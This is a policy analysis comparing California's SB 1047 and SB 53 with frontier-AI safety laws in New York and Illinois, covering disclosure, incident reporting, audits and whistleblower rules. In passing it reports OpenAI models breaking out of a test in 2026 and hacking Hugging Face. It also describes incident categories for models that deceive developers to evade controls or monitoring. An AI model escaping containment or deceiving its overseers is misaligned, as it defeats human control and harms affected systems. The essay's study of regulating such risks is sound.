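On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley would lead a group of experts to work out better guardrails. The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

In their report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill. Their principle was "trust but verify," meaning that the state should rely on developers' expertise, since developers know their models best, but make sure that outsiders can check their claims. They drew partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research into their products, and oil companies, which did not fully share what their own scientists had learned about the climate. In both industries, the firms with the best information had a reason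 to withhold it. In 2024, an index of major AI developers gave them average transparency scores of 34% on training data, 31% on risk mitigations and 15% on the effects of their models once in use.

The report also addressed Newsom's demand for empirical evidence. Bommasani and colleagues counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm. They pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They also said the risks had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

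They partly agreed with Newsom about size. Developers had begun to get better results by using more computing while a model answers a question, which a count of training operations does not include, and DeepSeek's R1 had shown that building a model with a given level of performance now took less computing. They still considered thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advised lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as the number.

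Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 three weeks after the working group's final report. Until then it had been a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the working group for the new requirements that companies publish safety protocols and report critical incidents. He argued, much as he had for SB 1047 in 2024, that the bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

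The table compares SB 1047, as the legislature passed it, with the SB 53 that Newsom signed in September 2025.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Compute kept, cost test replaced |
| Safety protocol | Due before training; must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company publishes and follows its own framework | Softened |
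| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Full shutdown | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days | Softened |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Yes | No | Dropped |
| Penalties | Share of training cost, plus damages | Civil penalties | Softened |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees and contractors | Mainly staff who work on risk | Softened |
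| Board of Frontier Models | Yes | No; an existing department reviews the definitions | Dropped |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Kept |

### What kind of learning this was

Wiener, Newsom and the working group clearly learned something between 2024 and 2025. It is harder to say how much of it came from experts and how much from politics, because the two agreed on most points. The report recommended disclosure, which was also what companies minded least. Expert advice and political convenience clearly diverged only on independent checks, and there the legislature took the politically easier course. Bommasani and colleagues called third-party evaluation a key instrument, though they did not prescribe an annual audit. The legislature cut the audit requirement from Wiener's July rewrite, leaving SB 53 to rely more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Winshell (2025), in *California's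 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

Even the political lesson is unclear. Wiener removed or weakened so many of SB 1047's provisions when he wrote SB 53 that nobody can tell which ones led Newsom to veto the earlier bill. Newsom might have signed SB 53 with a shutdown requirement, or with audits but no damages. Circumstances had also changed, since by then he had a report he had commissioned and the US Senate had refused to block state AI laws. The two decisions show that SB 53 as a package could become law in September 2025, but little about its individual provisions.

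A failed bill can still improve the next one. SB 1047's opponents had to state their objections in detail, and later drafters could use terms that hostile lawyers had already examined. The veto led directly to the working group, whose report is a better argument for transparency than anything legislators had in 2024. SB 53 is also arguably clearer than SB 1047. For example, it replaced the undefined "mass casualties" with a number.

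But the better-argued design was still untested. The report's evidence concerned AI models and other industries, and none of it came from developers trying to comply with SB 1047, because the bill was vetoed. No one found out whether the audits would have caught anything or the cluster checks would have identified a suspicious customer, as supporters hoped, or whether the liability rules would have driven companies to withhold their model weights, as critics predicted.

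Wiener now thinks SB 1047 should have become law. He said so after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, an event that California officials said did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the law that passed (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 looks better suited to such a case because the incidents it listed included models acting on their own and failures of control, but OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Even if the bill had required OpenAI to report the hack to the state within 72 hours, the report would not have prevented it. The episode exposed a gap in SB 53, but it is weaker evidence that SB 1047 would have worked.

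Newsom has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to study several ideas that resembled parts of the vetoed bill, including a "kill switch" and independent checks of safety frameworks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) attributes the change to growing public alarm after the break-ins. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The lesson of 2024 about what California would accept was therefore out of date within two years. Because the same governor reversed himself, new information probably played a part, but it came from the incidents rather than from experience with the rules.

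The veto also delayed learning whether a kill switch for AI models is feasible. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the Governor of California asked for advice on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of the kill switch, among other measures. Kay (2026), in *Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations*, reported doubts that one could be built at all. Had Newsom signed SB 1047, developers would have been working on that problem since January 2025, and auditors would have begun inspecting the results this year. Whether a developer can shut down every copy it controls is an engineering question that a drill at one company could largely answer without a comparison group.

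California may still run that trial. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed independent testing throughout a model's development and verified plans for shutting it down. The proposal would also let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 left that decision to the developer unless a court intervened. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026).

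## What information is California's SB 53 built to produce?

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. It requires developers to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, publish part of that, and report some of the rest to the state in confidence. From January 2027, state agencies must give lawmakers summaries of some of what they have received, but none of these summaries exists as of early December 2026.

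The case for starting with disclosure rests on what Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* is a guide to carrying out SB 53, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026. Its contributors are well informed but not neutral. The lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the California report that the law drew on, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that project, has since joined Anthropic.

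The table shows who produces each kind of information and who can see it under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Information | Who produces it | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public, with redactions | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | The public, with redactions | At or before each release |
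| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services (OES) | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers; the public may also report | OES, which may pass it on | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of imminent danger | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |
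| Whistleblower report | Employees who work on serious risks | The attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company | At any time |
| Yearly summaries and advice on definitions | Three state agencies | Lawmakers | From January 2027 |

### Who has to report

A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it has released nothing. The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Late amendments raised that threshold from $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

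The public cannot easily check which companies SB 53 covers, because the law does not create a register of covered developers or require them to disclose training compute. Outsiders have to estimate it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (a model weight) per token (a short piece of text). By that rule, a model with 400 billion parameters falls just under the law's compute threshold if trained on 40 trillion tokens, and just over it at 45 trillion. Developers seldom publish their parameter or token counts. The law also counts compute used for later reinforcement learning, which is even harder to estimate from outside.

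As of October 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, although other major labs would probably cross it soon (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, yet tests by a US government center had indicated that they were far easier to hijack, or to prompt into ignoring their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

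Because of this uncertainty, an outsider cannot tell whether a company that publishes no framework is below the threshold or breaking the law. The attorney general could investigate, but would first need some reason to suspect that company.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that coverage should depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They quoted the state's own experts, Bommasani and colleagues, who had cautioned that thresholds based on a company's size could miss small companies with influential and potentially risky models. SB 53 does cover some of those companies. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but it does not have to publish its risk assessments, which would be the most useful information. The legislature acknowledged in the law that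 smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that it might then have to legislate again.

### What developers publish

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which a large frontier developer must write, publish on its website and follow. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around the people or software overseeing it.

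The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is one of the more useful provisions for anyone trying to learn from the law. For example, a developer that stopped testing whether its models can help with biological weapons would have to explain why, and anyone could compare the two versions of the framework. However, the developer initially decides whether a change is material, the change can take effect before the public hears of it, and the law does not require the justification to be good.

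Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report about a model when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Smaller frontier developers' reports need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Most of this would appear in an ordinary product announcement.

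Large frontier developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their safety frameworks. They can put these summaries in a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a new model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law requires less detail than SB 1047 would have and does not require developers to disclose testing. A reader may therefore learn that a developer judged a risk acceptable without learning enough to repeat the assessment.

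SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. This makes the published documents somewhat better evidence than a press release, at least where they are specific.

### What the state receives in confidence

Developers often use a new model for their own research and programming before they release it, so a dangerous capability may first appear where no customer can see it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. The Assembly committee's analysis says earlier versions of the bill would have made these assessments public. Under the final law, only OES staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries, which are exempt from California's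 public records law. Developers also have some discretion, because the law requires a summary of "any assessment" and a company's own framework largely determines how often it must make one.

Incident reports go to the same office. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to an online portal, listed under the state's cybersecurity center, where developers and members of the public can file them. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

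- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

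An incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to file the report and can amend it later. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority might be the police rather than OES, so OES could still wait up to 15 days for its own report.

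Most of SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers events that have already harmed someone. Only the deception clause covers something like a near miss. Late amendments limited some categories to cases of actual harm. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt. The definition also left out OpenAI's 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, according to the officials Pho cited.

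California's self-driving car rules made companies report their mileage, but SB 53 requires no comparable measure of exposure. Frontier developers do not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services how many people use a model, how many hours it works unsupervised or how many tests they ran. If reported incidents rose from two to four in a year, nobody could tell from those reports whether models had become more dangerous or just more widely used.

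SB 53 also doesn't expressly provide for passing one developer's warning to another. OES and the attorney general may send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which presumably means California's. The list does not include other developers, and it does not clearly include officials in New York or Illinois. The law may therefore produce few documented cases in which one company's report leads another to fix the same flaw.

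Another clause could reduce the information California receives. OES may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, even if it doesn't require reports to be sent to California. This would spare developers from reporting the same incident twice, but it could leave OES without incident reports to summarize unless federal officials shared theirs.

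### What lawmakers should receive from January 2027

Each year, OES must report to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports must contain only anonymized, aggregated information. By January 1, the Department of Technology must send the legislature its first advice on whether to change the law's definitions. The recommendations Governor Newsom published in November are separate and came from his September executive order.

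OES will find it hard to write a useful anonymous report about so few companies. If only five developers could have filed a report, a sentence about a coding model that deceived its developer in March might identify one of them. OES could protect the company by giving only a total, but another government would learn very little from that. A total of zero would be especially ambiguous, because it could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events did not meet the definition, or that developers did not report them.

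The attorney general's count will also be incomplete, because it covers only reports that reach that office. It will leave out reports that employees make only through a company's internal channel or to a federal agency.

The Department of Technology has the broadest assignment of the three. It must consider whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. It must also favor definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. The first two criteria are reasons to keep a compute threshold, and the legislature could help meet the third by requiring developers to disclose their training compute.

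SB 53 has a regular process for correcting which companies it covers, but not which events they must report. The Department of Technology advises on the definition of a covered developer, but any change needs a new law. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust that definition by regulation. The department's assignment does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so Governor Newsom had to ask for advice on it separately in a September 2026 executive order, which proposed adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

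### Penalties

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden false statement, failing to report an incident or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the act, but it sets no civil penalty for violating them.

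A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and far less for the largest developers. The trade groups called the penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. But $1 million is the maximum, and a court should set a lower amount for a minor error. The law is less clear about what counts as one violation. If a developer skips five tests that its framework promised, the attorney general might argue for five violations and the developer for one.

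Finding a violation may be harder than proving it. The legislature dropped the proposed audits, so the attorney general will often depend on employees or on discrepancies between published documents to learn that a company has broken its framework.

### Should the state have set a minimum standard?

According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose. A company's framework has to describe its approach to each of the ten topics, but that approach can be undemanding. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a substantive safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

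The penalties may even encourage vagueness. If a developer promises to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to withhold any model that scores above a stated level, the attorney general can enforce that promise. A competitor that promises to "consider appropriate testing" has committed itself to almost nothing. A careful lawyer would prefer the vaguer promise, although public criticism, customers and the company's own safety staff may push for the specific one.

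Supporters have two good replies. The first is the evidence dilemma. In 2025, nobody could say with confidence which tests a state should require, and a poor standard might have outlasted the technology it was written for. The second comes from Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, which appears in the committee's analysis and argues that without such a law, competition could give developers growing incentives to cut back their existing safety and disclosure programs. Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly and give a reason. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the limited design, and raises more concern about five or ten other states each defining "frontier" differently.

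These are good reasons for not fixing a required level of safety in 2025, but weaker reasons for letting each company choose what to measure. The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, but the law standardizes little more than the topics. California could have required every large frontier developer to report the same few measurements without deciding what score was safe enough. That would have made the frameworks much easier to compare. Newsom's administration has since gone further, recommending in November that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.

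Outside verification is also mostly optional. A transparency report must state how far third-party evaluators took part, but a developer that used none can say so and still comply. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to build an auditing profession. SB 813 creates a system for approving independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. As Moses notes, neither requires developers to be audited. The executive order gives the state until May 2027 to set out how verification organizations can apply, so they could not have helped check anything in SB 53's first year.

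### How much can a developer hide?

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Some secrecy is necessary. A framework that explained exactly how a company guards its model weights would help thieves, and a detailed account of a biological test might help somebody repeat the dangerous part. The trade groups wanted to exempt sensitive information from disclosure altogether, instead of making developers justify each redaction. They also warned that the confidential summaries would make OES a target for criminals and foreign governments.

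Their warning about OES is reasonable, and the law addresses it by restricting access. The proposed exemption would have hindered learning more than it was worth, because companies could have left out information without readers knowing. When a company marks a redaction of the same information, readers can at least see that something is missing.

The final law's weakness is that nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not give the attorney general an express right to see the unredacted documents, so the attorney general would presumably have to rely on general investigative powers or a lawsuit. The September order asked for advice on having independent organizations verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Those organizations could also check the redactions if they saw the unredacted documents.

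### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

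Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

The law's whistleblower protections are stronger than usual in some respects, but few people qualify for them. The San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025 that amendments that September had removed contractors, board members and most ordinary staff, although the governor's expert group had favored protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. The legislature also settled for less than the experts had suggested on outside evaluation. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark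 on Whistleblower Protections* adds that the law's remedies are ambiguous and that it sets no proper time limit for claims. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, telling the Public Press that protecting too many people would invite unfair use of the protections and that the companies had legitimate trade secrets to protect.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. That is still a high bar, because the feared harm must be large enough to count as catastrophic. The Public Press overstated the limits on this protection when it reported that, apart from predictions of a mass-casualty catastrophe, employees are protected only after a safety problem has led to injury or death. The requirement of actual injury is part of the definition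 of a critical safety incident, which helps determine who is a covered employee but does not limit what that employee may report.

Other employees have some protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly leaves that protection in place. It also makes a large frontier developer liable for breaking its own framework, so a programmer outside the safety team who reports that the company skipped a test promised in its framework should be protected for reporting a violation.

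This leaves employees outside safety roles without clear protection under either law if they report a danger that breaks no rule. Vague frameworks widen this gap, because a company that promises less gives its employees fewer violations to report. Contractors have no clear protection under either law even if they report a violation, and according to the Institute for Law & AI, developers often use them for safety work such as red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

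### What California still has to decide

In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and colleagues identify several choices that SB 53 leaves open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to triage information about incidents. They expect the early choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years.

OES could make some of these choices without a new law. The statute lists what OES's reporting form must include, which probably leaves OES free to add questions about how widely a developer had released the model, or whether another company's model might have the same flaw. Developers might not have to answer them. OES could also sort the reports it receives, including voluntary ones about events below the legal threshold, into categories that show where safeguards failed. It would be best for OES to settle those categories before the first yearly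 report, because changing them afterward would make it hard for lawmakers to compare 2027 with 2028. Readers of Apple's disengagement reports had the same trouble when the company changed what it counted.

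## How much do the later state laws differ from SB 53?

The later laws don't differ much from SB 53. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer, a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. They also adopted the ten topics that a framework must cover and the contents of a transparency report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) called the three laws "very similar" in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit. A few of the smaller differences fill gaps in SB 53.

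The table compares the main terms. It includes the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 and later replaced.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE, June 2025 | New York RAISE, final | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, plus some distilled models | As in California, for models with some link to New York | As in California |
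| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None required | None required | None required | Yearly, from January 2028 |
| Whistleblower cover | Staff who work on risk; general state law covers others who report violations | None in the act | None in the act | Staff who work on risk; general state law covers others who report violations or serious dangers |
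| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 2026 | 90 days after becoming law | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |

### New York: from a ban to a disclosure law

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature in June 2025, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Deploying" included most uses inside the company. The developer would also have had to put appropriate safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them.

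The June bill measured a developer's size by its spending on computing, not its revenue. It also covered models made by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's output) if the computing cost more than $5 million. CSIS suggests that lawmakers had the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind, and that they later dropped the clause because it would have missed small, powerful models built in other ways. That explanation gives lawmakers too much credit, since the final law excludes cheap models however developers build them.

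Governor Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to change it through a follow-up bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment. That amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole June text before it took effect and replaced it with a near copy of SB 53. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

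New York's final law dropped the June bill's ban, its duty to put safeguards in place and its requirement for repeatable test records. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and narrowed the incidents that developers must report. Under the June bill, the theft of a model's weights or a critical failure of controls counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Under the final law, as in California, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury. New York therefore gave up most reports of near misses, which would have been the most useful for learning.

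The changes made to match California's law also added some duties. The final law treats a model's evasion of human control as a catastrophic risk in its own right, requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too.

New York kept or added several things that California lacks:

- **Faster reports.** A developer has 72 hours from when it has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred.
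- **A dedicated office.** It sits in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and large frontier developers pay its costs.
- **A public list.** Large frontier developers must file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed. Nobody outside the companies can be sure whom SB 53 covers, so this is a real improvement, though the list will omit smaller developers and will not give anyone's training compute.
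- **Wider sharing.** The office may pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to "other governmental entities", which seems to include other states. If a developer reports under an approved federal rule instead, it must send New York a copy.
- **Power to make rules.** The office can add reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, such as follow-up information after an incident.

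The rulemaking power matters most for learning, because it lets New York change what it collects without passing another law. For example, the office could ask developers how widely they use each model, which would supply the measure of exposure that SB 53 lacks. The office probably could not bring back the ban on risky models, because the power covers only information.

These differences look like responses to weaknesses in SB 53, but they did not come from experience with the law, which had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed the final text. Drafters can find many gaps just by reading a law closely.

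RAISE adds key protections beyond California's, as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* claims, but it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections. The bill as introduced in March 2025 would have protected whistleblowers more broadly than SB 53, including contractors, unpaid advisors who worked on risk, and corporate officers. Lawmakers had removed that section by June and never restored it, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. Employees in New York will have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

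### What the Illinois audit involves

The Illinois law combines SB 53's requirements with New York's reporting deadline, a public list similar to New York's, and an audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit has no counterpart in California or New York.

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed in May 2026 requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence and access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An auditor who wants to be rehired the next year still has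 a reason to be lenient, which is a familiar problem in financial auditing.

The standard for audits is "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but frontier AI safety has none as settled, so the first auditors will have to work out much of the method themselves.

Auditors will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-risk summaries, false statements and redactions, including whether it followed its own framework. They will not assess whether the framework is any good or whether the model is safe. The audit also excludes the sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, although auditors can check any incident procedures in the framework.

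The Illinois auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The auditor is therefore the first outsider with a routine chance to check whether a redaction was justified. The developer can impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on its premises or restricting their notes. Some of these rules are sensible for documents that describe how the developer guards its model weights, but a developer could also use such rules to slow the audit.

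The auditor's report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the method. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law does not expressly give either office a right to the unredacted report.

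A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million. A bad audit report carries no penalty by itself, but it could give Illinois's attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework, which is punishable. California's attorney general could use the same evidence, because developers will presumably write one framework for all three states, and breaking it also violates SB 53. Illinois's audits, which developers will pay for, may therefore give California the outside checks that its legislature cut.

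Illinois also closed a gap in whistleblower protection. California clearly protects employees outside safety roles only if they report a violation. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amended to mention the new law by name, also protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A programmer could therefore be protected for reporting a dangerous practice that breaks no rule. This will probably help few people, since the largest developers have most of their staff in other states.

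### Audits in earlier bills

Lawmakers in four states have put outside audits into at least six frontier AI bills, but only SB 315 has become law with the audit requirement intact. SB 1047 required a yearly audit when Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE, also required a yearly audit when Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025, but the version that passed in June did not. Wiener added an audit to SB 53 in July 2025, but it was gone by September. Michigan's House Bill 4668 still has one. In Illinois, Representative Didech proposed audits in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, a broader bill that also covered chatbots, before he sponsored SB 315 in the House.

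The audit clause that Illinois passed is largely the one that New York discarded. Both versions require a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", give it 90 days after it first qualifies, and cover the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". New York's drafters had probably adapted theirs from SB 1047. Illinois added the rules on competence and conflicts of interest but weakened the clause in places. New York's draft required auditors to list any noncompliance they identified, not just material deviations, and gave the attorney general the unredacted report on request.

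So a provision can fail in one state and become law in another, which suits the idea of states as laboratories. But Illinois cannot have chosen the audit because of results, since no state had ever run one. It also moved fast. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the sponsor filed her first amendment on May 11, 2026, that the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and that the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. (The haste shows in places. The act exempts whistleblower reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20.)

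As in California, the lesson about what could pass soon went out of date. A legislator studying the record in late 2025 would have concluded that mandatory audits could not pass, but within a year an audit requirement passed without a single vote against it in the Illinois House.

Readers who relied on secondary summaries could easily have misunderstood these changes. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the requirements of the June 2025 bill, which did not require them. Dougherty wrote that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies, and the National Law Review wrote that RAISE protects employees from retaliation. Neither provision appears in the June text or the final one. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* dates the Illinois transparency reports to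 2028, but the statute delays only the framework and the audit. Even the careful CSIS report wrongly gives Illinois California's 15-day deadline and suggests that auditors could face penalties, although the penalty clause names only developers. Another state can learn little from a law if its staff rely on an inaccurate account of what it requires.

### California's voluntary version

In September 2026 California returned to outside checks with SB 813, but it did not bring back the audit duty. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognizes as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must convene working groups on standards, publish its criteria, and decide how to suspend an organization that misrepresents its work or has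 a serious conflict of interest. Each organization must later report its methods to the agency and the legislature every year.

The law does not require developers to get an audit under a recognized standard, but those that do get a modest legal benefit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

Summaries of SB 813 are also misleading. GovBuddy's description, printed above the text, says SB 813 creates a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that an earlier draft did, but the final law does not. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* correctly calls the system voluntary but also calls it the first in the nation, although CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut had already enacted the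 same model.

SB 813 could still be useful to Illinois, which requires audits but doesn't define who is competent to do them. California is defining that under SB 813, although it doesn't require any audits itself. The two laws' main dates fall on the same day, and SB 813 directs the agency to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits done for similar purposes where it can. If developers hire California-approved organizations for their Illinois audits, the two laws will work as a single, mostly unplanned system.

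### What CSIS compared

The CSIS report is the most systematic comparison so far. It compares the texts of nine frameworks up to June 2026 and records which provisions each contains. Six are state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, RAISE, SB 315, Michigan's House Bill 4668 and Massachusetts's Senate Bill 2630. The other three are the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a model framework that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

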